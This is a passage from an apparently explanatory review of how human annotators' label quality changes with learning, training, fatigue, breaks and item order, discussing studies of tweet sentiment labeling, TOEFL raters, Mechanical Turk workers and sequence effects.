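The longer early phase in the longer sessions may be partly an artifact of the method. Räbiger compared each group's first *i* labeling times with its last *i* to find where the difference stopped being significant. With 50 tweets, the two sets overlap once *i* passes 25, so the difference has to shrink. With 150 tweets, they don't overlap until *i* passes 75. However, a separate check with fitted curves also put the early phase at about 20 tweets in the shorter sessions and 40 in the longer ones.

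To see whether the labels changed too, Räbiger trained simple models on each student's early labels and on an equal number of her last ones. The models gave a new tweet the label she had given to the most similar tweets in the training set. At both sites, models trained on late labels predicted her other labels better than models trained on early ones.

This doesn't prove that the early labels were worse. The early models had to predict labels from after the early phase, while the late models predicted labels from the same phase as their training data. If a student changed her standard at tweet 20 but was otherwise perfectly consistent, her early model would still do worse than her late one.

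A second analysis of the same data avoids this problem. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, separated the first 25 tweets each student labeled from the next 25, and trained and tested models within each set. They compared models trained on easy tweets with models trained on difficult ones. Difficult tweets took longer to label, divided the students or had an uncertain model prediction.

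The researchers made 54 comparisons for each set, varying the site, the similarity measure and the number of training tweets. In the first 25 tweets, the models trained on easy tweets did better in 13 comparisons and tied in 31. In the next 25, they did better in 36 and tied in 12, and scored up to 6 percent higher in the plotted examples. Räbiger and colleagues suggest that early labels may be so noisy that a tweet's difficulty hardly matters. That is plausible, but the comparisons reuse the same labels many times, so the evidence is weaker than the counts make it look.

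The tweets also had no agreed answers. Both analyses tested models against labels from the same student, so they measured how predictable she was, not how accurate. Räbiger, Spiliopoulou and Saygın (2018), in *How do annotators label short texts?*, found that students kept refining their idea of positive and negative sentiment after the early phase, so learning can continue after labeling time has dropped.

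### Consistent, in agreement or correct

Davis's *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment* cites research by Weigle and Lim in which essay raters tended to become more internally consistent with experience but didn't necessarily agree more with each other. Even when a group of raters does come to agree, it can converge on the wrong answer.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* measured how well annotators agreed with each other and with their own earlier labels. Its 25 annotators labeled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others, then the first 30 again. Agreement between annotators barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.442. Their certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5.

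Some of the changes look like category learning. In the second round, the annotators used the technique "Liking" 25 percent less often and "Labeling" 46 percent more often, and the most common substitution was "Labeling" for "Liking." The researchers think the annotators were replacing a broad, intuitive category with a more specific one. There were no agreed answers to check against, so it's also possible that the annotators came to overuse "Labeling."

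The researchers then used the labels to teach language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model's labels overlapped with the annotators' majority labels on other dialogues by an average of 0.521 when it was given 30 first-round dialogues as examples, and 0.536 when it was given 30 second-round dialogues. But the annotators had attended a calibration session just after the first round, and the test labels came from the middle of the project, after that session. The second-round labels may therefore have matched the test labels better because the annotators were applying a shared standard, not because the later labels were more accurate.

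### What examples teach and what training adds

Davis (2016), in *The influence of training and experience on rater performance*, asked 20 experienced English teachers to score recorded answers from the TOEFL speaking test, an exam whose established scores make it possible to test raters' accuracy. They scored 100 answers before training and 100 in each of three later sessions, over about three weeks.

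In the first session, the teachers had scored examples but no rubric. During the training that followed, they studied the rubric, went through examples with explanations, and practiced scoring, seeing the reference score after each attempt.

Even before training, the teachers' severity and internal consistency were as good as those of raters in operational language tests. Training increased their agreement with each other and with the reference scores. *Rater expertise in a second language speaking assessment*, Davis's dissertation on the same experiment, reports that training changed their severity little. In later sessions, further experience had little effect on their consistency, but their agreement with the reference scores kept improving somewhat.

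This suggests that experienced teachers can learn to use a scale from scored examples alone. But Davis had no group that scored without examples, so the teachers' earlier experience could explain much of their good start. No group skipped the training either, so some of the later improvement could have come from practice on the first 100 answers. The training combined a rubric, explanations and feedback, so the study can't separate their effects.

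Still, the instructions seem to have changed what the teachers noticed. When they described their thinking after training, they more often mentioned how well a speaker developed the topic, which the training had specifically covered. Examples can show a rater where a 3 ends and a 4 begins, but without an explanation she has to guess which differences between the examples matter. Having that explanation may be why training improved agreement among people who were already consistent.

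A manager can also choose examples to suit each item. In *DEXA* (2020), non-experts highlighted the patients, treatments and outcomes in reports of clinical trials, and a system retrieved expert-labeled examples for each item. *DEXA* reports high agreement between these non-experts and experts.

Complete beginners may gain more from instruction than Davis's teachers did. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment*, 82 untrained raters judged 112 recordings of English learners. The raters' backgrounds and attitudes partly explained about 20 percent of the variance in their scores, and whether the rater was a native speaker mattered most. A short online training greatly reduced these influences in a subsample of very severe and very lenient raters. Raters chosen for extreme scores tend to be less extreme the next time even without training, so training may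 not account for the whole reduction.

*A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment* (2016) found that scores from 14 new raters had much the same average, spread and reliability as scores from 16 highly experienced raters. But all 14 had first passed an accuracy test, so the result doesn't show that training would bring every newcomer to that level.

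### Starting with easy items

Raters may also learn faster if their tasks come in a helpful order. Lee, Klie and Gurevych tested this in *Annotation Curricula to Implicitly Train Non-Expert Annotators* (2021) with 40 volunteers, who matched each tweet about Covid-19 to one of six common misconceptions. The researchers controlled the difficulty by making the five wrong options more or less similar to the right one.

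Everyone labeled the same ten tweets first, and the groups didn't differ significantly on them. Four groups of ten people then labeled another 50 tweets in different orders:

| Order of the tweets | Mean time per tweet | Median time per tweet | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.3 s | 18.2 s | 84.7% |
| Known difficulty, easy to hard | 21.2 s | 18.0 s | 85.6% |
| Difficulty estimated by a language model | 23.2 s | 18.6 s | 83.6% |
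| Difficulty predicted from each person's own labeling times | 26.4 s | 20.7 s | 83.6% |

The mean time was 22 percent lower with the order based on known difficulties than with random order, and 15 percent lower with the order based on the language model's difficulty estimates. Both differences were statistically significant. The personalized order didn't significantly reduce the time, and accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the groups.

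The median times are nearly the same for random and easy-to-hard order, so the time saved by easy-to-hard order comes from fewer very slow annotations. Lee and colleagues capped long times at about 156 seconds. Ten annotations reached the cap, all in the random group. Without them, that group's mean would be about 24.7 seconds, which removes more than two-fifths of the gap. Those annotators may have met a hard tweet before they were ready, or been interrupted.

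The significance tests also treat each group's 500 annotations as independent, although they came from only ten people. The evidence that starting with easy items saves time is therefore suggestive at best, and there is no sign that it made these volunteers more accurate. Ordering items from easy to hard also makes learning harder to measure, because the rising difficulty can hide a rater's improvement.

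### Is faster work better or worse?

A new rater's increase in speed doesn't reliably show that she has become either skilled or careless. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, the average time per dialogue fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes between two rounds on the same dialogues, with no significant change in agreement between annotators. Some of that speedup could have come from remembering the dialogues, but annotators also got faster over the roughly 174 new ones in between.

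In Davis's study, the most accurate teachers generally took longer to decide than the least accurate ones and went back to the examples more often. This compares different people, so it doesn't conflict with the idea that each person gets faster and better with practice. Suppose rater A goes from 60 seconds an item to 45 while her accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent, and rater B goes from 40 seconds to 25 while her accuracy rises from 70 to 75 percent. Both improve as they speed up, but A is still slower and more accurate than B.

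Labeling time is also a poor guide to which items cause mistakes. Lee and colleagues compared every pair of their five difficulty levels and found that accuracy differed significantly in nine of the ten comparisons, but labeling time in only four. A rater's accuracy on reference items is a better check. Over a long campaign, a change in speed may also be due to fatigue.

### Should the first items be thrown away?

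Lambert advises buyers to expect to discard more of the early batches. This makes sense if newcomers have misunderstood the task, but if their early labels are only noisier, discarding them can make the dataset worse.

Suppose two experienced raters and one newcomer independently give yes/no labels to the same item. The experienced raters are each right 90 percent of the time and the newcomer 80 percent. A majority vote of all three is right 95.4 percent of the time. If the manager drops the newcomer's label and breaks ties with a coin flip, accuracy falls to 90 percent. If a third experienced rater replaces the newcomer, the majority vote is right 97.2 percent of the time. So the newcomer's label is worth keeping unless the manager can afford a third experienced rater.

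If newcomers all make the same mistake, such as taking "harmful" to include any swear word, their errors won't cancel out, and several of them can outvote one experienced rater. The manager should then have the affected items labeled again. If each pair has only one label, as in many preference datasets, dropping that label instead of replacing it also removes the pair from training.

The longer raters stay, the smaller the share of their work that is lost by discarding their early labels. Dropping the first 20 labels loses 40 percent of the work of someone who labels 50 items, but only 0.2 percent of the work of someone who labels 10,000. Starting long-term raters on practice items that never enter the dataset, or having them redo their first items later, therefore adds little to their total work.

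The early phases in the tweet study show when labeling speed leveled off in one fairly simple task, so they shouldn't serve as a general cut-off. Change can take much longer in other work. For example, classroom observers' severity can shift considerably over their first days of scoring. A manager can instead put reference items throughout the early work and set the cut-off where newcomers' accuracy stops improving.

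## Does fatigue lower label quality, within a session and over months?

Raters who have learned a task may later do it worse because they are tired or bored, or because they have worked out how little effort will get their work accepted. People often call all three causes fatigue, but each should show up differently in the data and needs a different remedy.

A tired rater is less able to do the work even when she tries. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) cites research linking long stretches of repetitive work to slower reactions, lower output and poorer decisions. A tired rater should therefore get slower and make more errors, then recover after a rest.

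A bored rater can still do the work but has stopped paying attention. Her errors should come in bursts between stretches of normal work, and a change of task should help her as much as a rest.

A rater who does only what is needed for acceptance is "satisficing". She is likely to get faster, give the same label many times in a row, and make most of her errors where nobody checks. Rest won't change this behavior, but a stricter acceptance rule might. Long runs of one label can't distinguish satisficing from boredom, since a bored rater may also repeat the same label. Speed is more useful for recognizing tiredness, because tired raters are likely to slow down as they make more errors.

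How tired people feel is a poor guide to how well they are working. In *Test length and cognitive fatigue*, people took versions of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, that lasted three and a half, four and a half or five and a half hours. They felt more tired as time went on, yet they did better on average in the longer versions than in the shortest. In a 2011 study by Drave, described in *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks* (Mahshanian and Shahnazari, 2020), three raters marked essays on screen over four hours. They reported fatigue, but Drave found no sign of it in their scores.

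### A day of scoring

*A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters on four work schedules that differed in shift length (total scoring time in a day) and session length. The raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers from the TOEFL speaking test, including 5,446 reference items.

Raters were highly accurate overall, but those with shorter shifts or sessions got through more work, and scored it more accurately and consistently, than those with longer ones. Raters were most accurate and consistent in a six-hour shift split into three two-hour sessions.

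Raters on the longer schedules were both slower and less accurate, which fits tiredness better than satisficing. Comparing schedules doesn't show whether they got worse hour by hour or held back from the start because they knew a long day lay ahead. A manager would shorten the sessions in either case, but only an hour-by-hour decline would make the last labels of the day worse than the first.

Fatigue might also change how severe a rater is. Mahshanian and Shahnazari had four experienced English teachers each score and comment on 28 student essays in a three-hour session. The teachers gave significantly higher scores to the last 12 essays than to the first 16, and the highest scores to the last four. They also wrote fewer comments as they went on.

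Two of the teachers scored the essays in the reverse order of the other two. Across all four teachers, the same eight essays therefore filled the first four and last four positions, so differences in quality can't explain why the last four scored higher. Mahshanian and Shahnazari attribute the higher scores to fatigue, which is plausible given the dwindling comments. But the teachers may also have adjusted their expectations as they read more essays, and four people are too few to show how common the pattern is.

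Radiologists' work also varies with the time of day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a study by Vosshenrich and colleagues of 117,402 reports that trainee radiologists drafted and senior staff reviewed. The similarity between draft and final report generally fell over the working day but rose temporarily around midday. That rise, which became weaker late in the week, would be expected if the trainees were tired and lunch helped. However, similarity isn't the same as accuracy, and the cases and senior reviewers may have differed between morning and afternoon.

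### Eighteen workers out of 2,571

Mou and colleagues also looked for workers whose accuracy declined in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowdworkers sorted small photographs into ten categories such as "cat" and "truck". Each worker labeled 200 photographs in sequence, and average accuracy was 94.9 percent. For 18 workers, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first 100 labels and the next 100. Other workers stayed accurate on the same photographs, so harder images don't explain the declines.

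Nine of the 18 met the dataset's attention-check standard of 75 percent correct, so a manager relying on those checks would have missed those nine.

The declines took different forms. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs, then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped to about 15 percent accuracy somewhere between the 100th and 120th photographs, then returned to her earlier level. With ten categories, random clicking would get about 10 percent right, so she had probably stopped looking at the photographs. This looks more like boredom or an interruption than tiredness, which wouldn't disappear so quickly without a rest. A third worker improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered.

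The 18 workers are 0.7 percent of the 2,571, but that isn't the share who tire, because Mou and colleagues selected only large falls in accuracy. They were building a system that decides when to hand a case to a human expert, and they wanted realistic examples of experts whose accuracy changes. The 18 exclude workers whose accuracy fell by eight points and workers who lapsed in the first half and recovered in the second.

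Some large falls will also happen by chance. The probability of a fall this large between two sets of 100 photographs is roughly 1 in 2,000 for a worker with a constant 95 percent chance of being right, and about 1 in 30 if that chance is 80 percent. To estimate the general decline, an analyst would have to include every worker and compare the falls with the rises. Still, the 18 cases show that a worker's accuracy can fall sharply within 200 simple items, long before the end of a working day.

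### Do breaks help?

Very short breaks can improve performance on dull work. *Comparing Relaxation Versus Mastery Microbreak Activity* randomly assigned 199 people to have either no break or a 40-second break in the middle of a monotonous task. Some breaks were for relaxing and others gave people something to master. People who had a break performed better and felt more detached from the work, but their mood was no better.

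Breaks may help less with harder work. The New Daily's *micro breaks still a mystery* (2022) reports on a review of 22 studies of breaks lasting up to ten minutes. The reviewers found that people who took such breaks had more energy and less fatigue. Longer breaks tended to go with better performance on creative or clerical tasks, but less so on mentally demanding ones. The reviewers thought people might need breaks of more than ten minutes for those tasks.

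Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, tested breaks with 270 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. Each worker got at least an hour's worth of one of three tasks: evaluating Wikipedia articles, deciding whether to merge database entries, or identifying the subject of an image. Workers had no breaks, breaks with a comic to read, or breaks with a game in which they could gamble some of their earnings. Each combination of task and break condition had 30 workers.

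The main outcome was how long workers stayed. Read in the usual way, the regression results imply that the comic more than quadrupled the number of article evaluations per worker and the game nearly tripled it. For the database task, the comic nearly tripled the amount of work and the game had no clear effect. On the quick image task, workers who got the game did less than half as much as those without breaks. Rzeszotarski and colleagues suggest that the game only distracted them from work that already took little effort.

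Accuracy improved slightly with breaks, but not significantly. The experiment therefore shows that the right break can lead people to keep working, but not that it improves their labels. Such a break could even lower average quality if the people it keeps from quitting are the most tired, though there was no sign of that here.

None of these experiments alternated one kind of rating with another, so they don't show whether variety would help. It would have a drawback, since people need time to readjust when they switch tasks. Rzeszotarski and colleagues think this is why the game helped workers so little on the database task, which required quite different thinking from the game.

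Raters who decide for themselves when to rest may return to work too soon. Hata and colleagues cite earlier research in which people misjudged how much rest they needed and resumed before they had recovered. Some projects therefore impose a timetable. For *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a dataset of 3,000 Bangla memes, annotators worked six to seven hours a day in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes, with compulsory breaks of 10 to 15 minutes. The project also set a soft limit of 40 to 50 memes a day, or about seven minutes per meme, after annotators reported that beyond this they became less attentive and found it harder to judge sarcasm and offensiveness. Their reports justify the precaution, but they don't show that the labels would have been worse without it.

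### Months on Mechanical Turk

The best evidence that raters stay steady over months comes from Hata and colleagues, who analyzed millions of annotations that Mechanical Turk workers made for a large image dataset. In separate tasks, workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, and verified whether other workers' questions and answers fitted the image. The description task ran for nine months, and the other two ran for three months each.

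For the first two tasks, accuracy was the share of a worker's descriptions or question-answer pairs that a majority of other workers judged correct. For verification, it was how often the worker agreed with the majority. The analysis covered workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, or roughly five to seven hours of work.

| Task | All workers | Workers with 100+ tasks | Their share of all annotations | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
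|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 2,674 | 657 | 94.5% | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 2,179 | 128 | 70.5% | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Verifying | 3,913 | 177 | 66.3% | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Average accuracy changed by little more than a point in any task. Individual workers' accuracy rose or fell by about three points on average, and some of that change must be noise.

The majority votes would not have revealed a change if all the workers had drifted together. To check, Hata and colleagues sent 15,000 descriptions and question-answer pairs to new workers six months later. The new majority matched the old one 99.3 percent of the time, so a large shared drift is unlikely.

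Workers did get faster, and their writing became more repetitive. The time per verification fell from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4 with no loss of accuracy. The share of two-word sequences that were unique, measured across consecutive tasks, fell from 82.4 to 78.4 percent for descriptions and from 60.7 to 54.0 percent for questions. A few workers wrote nearly the same generic phrases for every image. By the researchers' definition, about 7 percent of description workers and 2 percent of question writers were satisficing.

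These phrases were true, so they counted as good work under the accuracy measure. Checking only whether a label is acceptable can miss a decline in effort.

Hata and colleagues also scaled each worker's time on the job from 0 percent at her first task to 100 percent at her last. This works well for finding a lasting trend, but it can hide tiredness within a day.

### Did workers do only as much as they had to?

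Steady accuracy could mean that workers had found the minimum level that was accepted and stayed there. Hata and colleagues tested this with 1,134 new workers. Each task had 58 yes/no questions about whether a description fitted part of an image, including three attention checks with known answers. A worker's rating was the percentage of their last 30 checks that they had answered correctly.

The researchers randomly assigned workers to a threshold of 96 or 70 percent. Work could be rejected if the worker's rating was below the threshold, unless she got all the checks in that task right. Half the workers in each group could see their rating, and the others learned only whether their work was accepted.

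| Threshold | Average rating, rating visible | Average rating, rating hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| 70% | 93.6% | 93.3% |

Neither the threshold nor its visibility had a significant effect. Workers who knew that 70 percent was enough still got about 94 percent of the checks right.

The stricter threshold affected who stayed, and workers seem to have left rather than tried harder. Of the 267 workers who could see their rating and faced the 96 percent threshold, 200 stopped once their rating fell below it. With the 70 percent threshold, nearly everyone who fell below it carried on, and many recovered.

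The experiment couldn't detect subtle slacking, because the checks were deliberately obvious. One paired the description "A very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. A worker could get that right at a glance and still be careless about harder questions. The average worker also did only about ten tasks, or 40 minutes of work, so the experiment is evidence about satisficing but not about the effects of months of labeling.

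### The first five tasks and the workers who left

If workers are steady, a small sample of their early work should predict their later work. Hata and colleagues tested this with question writers who had completed at least 200 tasks. They used each worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks, which contained 70 question-answer pairs, to predict their accuracy on the last 10 percent of their tasks. The prediction was off by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 points when they predicted the overall average for everyone.

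Using the first 200 tasks reduced the error only to 3.0 points. A more flexible model that allowed for early learning lowered it to 1.4 points, but this figure may be too low. For a worker who stopped after exactly 200 tasks, the first 200 include the last 10 percent, which the model had to predict.

Hata and colleagues conclude that requesters can find good workers early and then check them less. Checking less would be risky if the workers couldn't leave. The people in this analysis could stop whenever they were tired or bored, and the analysis excludes anyone who stopped before 100 tasks, so it may underestimate fatigue.

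The result is still useful despite this objection, for two reasons. First, the workers with at least 100 tasks produced most of the annotations, so their steadiness matters to anyone using the dataset. Second, the curves run up to each worker's last task. If workers typically got worse for a long time before quitting, their accuracy should have fallen towards the end, but on average it hardly did. They seem to have left before their work suffered, or for other reasons.

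But quality may have held up because workers were free to leave. The median worker in the description group did 349 tasks during a nine-month project, choosing when to work. Those tasks took about 23 hours, which a full-time rater works in three days.

### Three students and 3,500 tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less stable project. Three undergraduates labeled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language they all spoke natively. After training on 65 tweets, they labeled each tweet in seven batches of 500 as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate.

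The researchers measured agreement between the students with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The version used here assumes that guessers would choose each of the five labels equally often, so chance agreement is 20 percent. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, which means two students agreed on about 94 percent of tweets at first and about 68 percent at the end. The sharpest fall, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

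The students' runs of identical labels also got longer, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clearer for two of the students than for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of labeling on autopilot.

However, attentive raters can also produce runs of this length. If tweets with the dataset's final proportions of positive, negative and neutral labels came in random order, a perfectly attentive rater's runs would average about 1.6 tweets. Someone who used only two labels, equally often, would average 2. Longer runs could therefore mean that later batches had fewer positive tweets. All three students labeled the same tweets, so a change in the tweets wouldn't explain why the increase was clearer for two of them. But those two may have started using fewer labels without paying less attention.

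Labeling speed didn't explain the disagreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the biggest speedup came between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most after speed had leveled off. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed on as on tweets they agreed on. As quality falls, tired raters should slow down and satisficing raters should speed up, so the timing supports neither explanation.

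### Why was agreement almost perfect within a minute?

What predicted agreement best was how close together in time the three students had labeled a tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who label a tweet within minutes of each other probably have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases in similar ways. If each student's standard drifts from day to day, labels made days apart should agree less, which could explain why kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.65 after a day.

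It is a much less convincing explanation for 0.98. Kappa falls to 0.80 once the gap exceeds a minute and stays there for gaps of up to a day. A rater's standard is unlikely to change that much in a few minutes and then hold steady for hours.

It is also odd that 901 tweets had gaps under a minute and only 120 had gaps between a minute and an hour. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, three people would have to start together and stay within a few tweets of each other to produce this pattern. The students may have sat in the same room and talked about the tweets, or one may have called out the answers.

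Abdulmumin and colleagues say that the students worked independently and couldn't see each other's labels, but hiding the labels on screen wouldn't stop the students from talking. A kappa of 0.98 means that pairs of students agreed on more than 98 percent of these tweets, even though they often disagreed elsewhere about where negative ended and neutral began. When the two annotators in the "rather than" study labeled items again, they matched their own earlier answers only 76 and 84 percent of the time. The tasks were different, but it would be surprising if three people working independently agreed with each other so much more than those annotators agreed with themselves.

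None of this proves that the students worked together. They could have started a session at the same time, kept a similar pace and agreed because the tweets were easy. The released timestamps allow a partial check, since joint work would be more likely if all three students repeatedly paused and resumed at the same moments.

Joint work could also explain much of the apparent fall in quality, if raters went from working together to working alone. The average gap between the first and last label was less than a day in the first two batches but more than 20 days in the seventh. If 82 percent of a batch had a kappa of 0.98 and the rest had 0.65, the batch's kappa would be 0.92, the same as in the first batch. Joint work probably isn't the whole explanation, since the last batch's kappa of 0.60 is below the 0.65 for tweets labeled more than a day apart.

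Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend short deadlines for each batch and, where possible, live sessions in which everyone labels the same tweets. If the high agreement came from annotators talking to each other, live sessions would raise kappa without making the labels more accurate. Abdulmumin and colleagues also recommend having annotators relabel a small fixed set at the start of each batch, which would be a better check for drift.

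### When quality holds and when it falls

The Mechanical Turk workers and the Setswana students differed in so many ways that no single difference can explain the results. The studies also used different measures, as Hata and colleagues tracked how often each worker was right, while Abdulmumin and colleagues tracked how often three people agreed. Still, some explanations have more support than others.

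Whether raters are free to stop probably matters a lot. Mechanical Turk workers could leave whenever they liked, and in the threshold experiment many did so when their ratings fell. The students had to finish all seven batches. The TOEFL raters also worked fixed schedules, and those with longer shifts or sessions were less accurate.

Fatigue probably also lowers quality less when items are clear. A tired rater can still tell a woman in a white dress from a sailboat. Deciding whether an ironic tweet about politics is negative or neutral takes more thought. This was the students' most common disagreement, and it became more common in the later batches.

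Both groups were paid, the students at the university's hourly rate, but the students also had coursework to do. The fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the seventh with the end of the semester. Abdulmumin and colleagues think this pressure led the students to spread their work over more days. It may also have made them less careful, but with only three students and one academic calendar, the timing could be a coincidence.

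Label quality is therefore most likely to stay steady when people choose their own hours and the right answer is obvious, and most likely to fall when they must finish a fixed amount of ambiguous work alongside other obligations. A manager of the second kind of work shouldn't rely on a rater's first five tasks to predict later quality. She should keep sessions to two hours or less and put reference items in the last hour of the day and the last weeks of the contract, including some borderline ones that a tired rater could get wrong.

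## How do recently seen items change the next judgment?

Even a rested, attentive rater may be influenced by the item she has just seen. Suppose she has just given a bad translation 20 out of 100, and she would normally give the next one 60. Her score might move towards the 20, to 57 for example, which is called assimilation, or away from it, perhaps to 63, which is called contrast.

A suggested label can also shift a rater's score toward it. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) warn that people who review labels suggested by a language model may rely on them too much. They expect researchers to use this kind of review increasingly often. If a model had proposed 80 for the translation, the rater might give it 68 instead of 60. This effect, anchoring, resembles assimilation, but the suggestion stays with the item whatever order the items come in. To measure it, a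 manager would have to show the suggestion to some raters and hide it from others.

### A model with one previous item

A simple model of assimilation and contrast is:

yₜ = qₜ − s + b(yₜ₋₁ − m) + eₜ

Here yₜ is the rater's score for item t, qₜ is the item's quality, s is her severity, yₜ₋₁ is the score she gave the previous item, m is her usual average score and eₜ is random error. Her scores assimilate if b is positive and contrast if b is negative. For the translation above, qₜ − s is 60. If m is 50 and b is 0.1, she gives it 57 after a 20 and 63 after an 80. If b is −0.1, she gives it 63 after a 20 and 57 after an 80.

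Without random order, b is hard to estimate. Five posts from the same angry thread will get similar scores because the posts are alike, even if the rater judges each one in isolation. Shuffling makes the quality of one item unrelated, on average, to the quality of the next. If items that follow weak ones still get lower scores than items that follow strong ones, the rater must be responding to the order.

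Even when items are shuffled, the previous score depends partly on the rater's state at the time. If she is lenient for half an hour, neighboring scores will all be high, and b will look positive even though no item has influenced the next. The analyst can avoid this by replacing yₜ₋₁ with a measure of the previous item's quality that doesn't depend on the rater's state, such as an expert's score. Giving each rater a different order also helps, because the same item then follows a weak one for some raters and a strong one for others.

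In this model, an item's influence fades quickly. If b is 0.1, a score 30 points above average raises the next score by 3 points, the one after that by 0.3 and the third by 0.03.

### Assimilation in translation scores, the opposite in yes/no labels

*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) fitted a model of this kind to several existing datasets. In one, at least 15 crowdworkers scored each batch of 100 Spanish–English translations on a 100-point slider. After the researchers put each worker's scores on a common scale, b was 0.030 for good workers and 0.192 for workers whose scores had failed quality checks. For good workers, b fell from 0.044 in the first third of the batch to 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues suggest that these workers were still learning to use the scale at the start. Workers whose scores had failed the checks showed no such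 decline, perhaps because they weren't trying.

Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the gap only to 0.12, because everyone with the same batch saw its translations in the same order.

These figures don't fit together well, since a b of 0.030 would produce a gap of only about 0.07 for good workers. The direct comparison may overstate the effect because there were just 12 batches, each in one fixed order, and good translations may have followed other good ones by chance. The estimate of b may understate it because the researchers measured each translation's quality by the average score of good workers who had all seen the same order, and that average already included some of the assimilation. The true effect is probably between the two estimates, which is small for any single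 score.

In two yes/no tasks, workers tended to avoid repeating their previous label. They decided whether one sentence followed from another in the first task, and which of two events came first in the second. The analysis predicted each label from the worker's previous label and the expert answer. Among workers who were at least 60 percent accurate, the coefficient for the previous label was −0.169 in the sentence task and −0.567 in the event task. These are changes in log-odds, so they aren't comparable with b. In the sentence task, a worker who would choose a label half the time after using the other one would choose it about 46 percent of the time after using the same one. In the event task, she would choose it about 36 percent of the time.

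This could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after one outcome the other is due. A worker who expects half the answers to be "true" may become suspicious after several in a row. For judgments about the order of events, the gambler's fallacy seems more likely to me, since neither answer makes the other look better or worse.

In another dataset, where workers rated headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were, good workers showed no significant effect. Six other ratings came between one anger rating and the next, for example, which may have weakened the influence of the first on the second. The dataset was also small.

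Raters sometimes notice contrast effects in their own judgments. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators scored texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). One annotator later said that after several subjective texts in a row, she might have started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective. The texts were in random order, which can still place several similar texts in a row.

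### Fewer offensive labels by the fiftieth tweet

Judgments can shift gradually over a batch even if no single item has much influence. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analyzed labels from 908 people who were each assigned 50 tweets to check for hate speech and offensive language. The 3,000 tweets were in random order within their batches. The fiftieth tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled as hate speech and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled as offensive language.

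These effects are small. In the same data, Kern and colleagues found that the share of hate speech labels ranged from 26.8 to 33.5 percent across the five screen layouts the annotators used.

The trends are also less certain than their p-values, both below 0.001, make them look. The reported standard errors are about what they would be if all 44,550 labels were independent, but about fifteen people labeled each tweet, and all of them saw it at the same position. If the early positions happened to contain more offensive tweets, that chance difference would appear in every annotator's labels. If the correlation between two people's labels for the same tweet were 0.4, the standard errors should be about 2.6 times as large, which would leave the trend for offensive language barely significant and the trend for hate speech not significant.

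If the trend is real, its cause is unclear. Annotators may have compared each tweet with worse ones they had already seen, or they may have become tired or bored, which Beck and colleagues consider possible. Since everyone saw a given batch in the same order, the data can't separate these causes.

### Scoring before seeing the whole range

A rater who has seen only a few items doesn't know how good or bad the rest will be. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, Wang and Pananjady (2022) studied this by showing crowdworkers circles of different sizes, one at a time. Workers placed each circle in one of ten bins, from the smallest tenth of the whole set to the largest. They knew how many circles there would be, but they couldn't change earlier answers.

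In one experiment, 240 workers saw five circles, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The later the circles appeared, the lower the average scores for the two smallest and the slightly higher the average score for the largest, so scores for different circles were closer together at the start. Workers probably avoided extreme scores early on because they expected more extreme circles to come. Even the first circle's score depended somewhat on its size, since workers had seen example shapes in the instructions and knew how big their screens were.

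In another experiment, 50 workers each rated ten circles on a scale from 1 to 10. Half saw five small circles and then five large ones, while the rest saw the same five large circles twice, in different orders. Workers who had started with small circles gave the large ones an average of 8.99. The other workers gave the same large circles an average of 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second.

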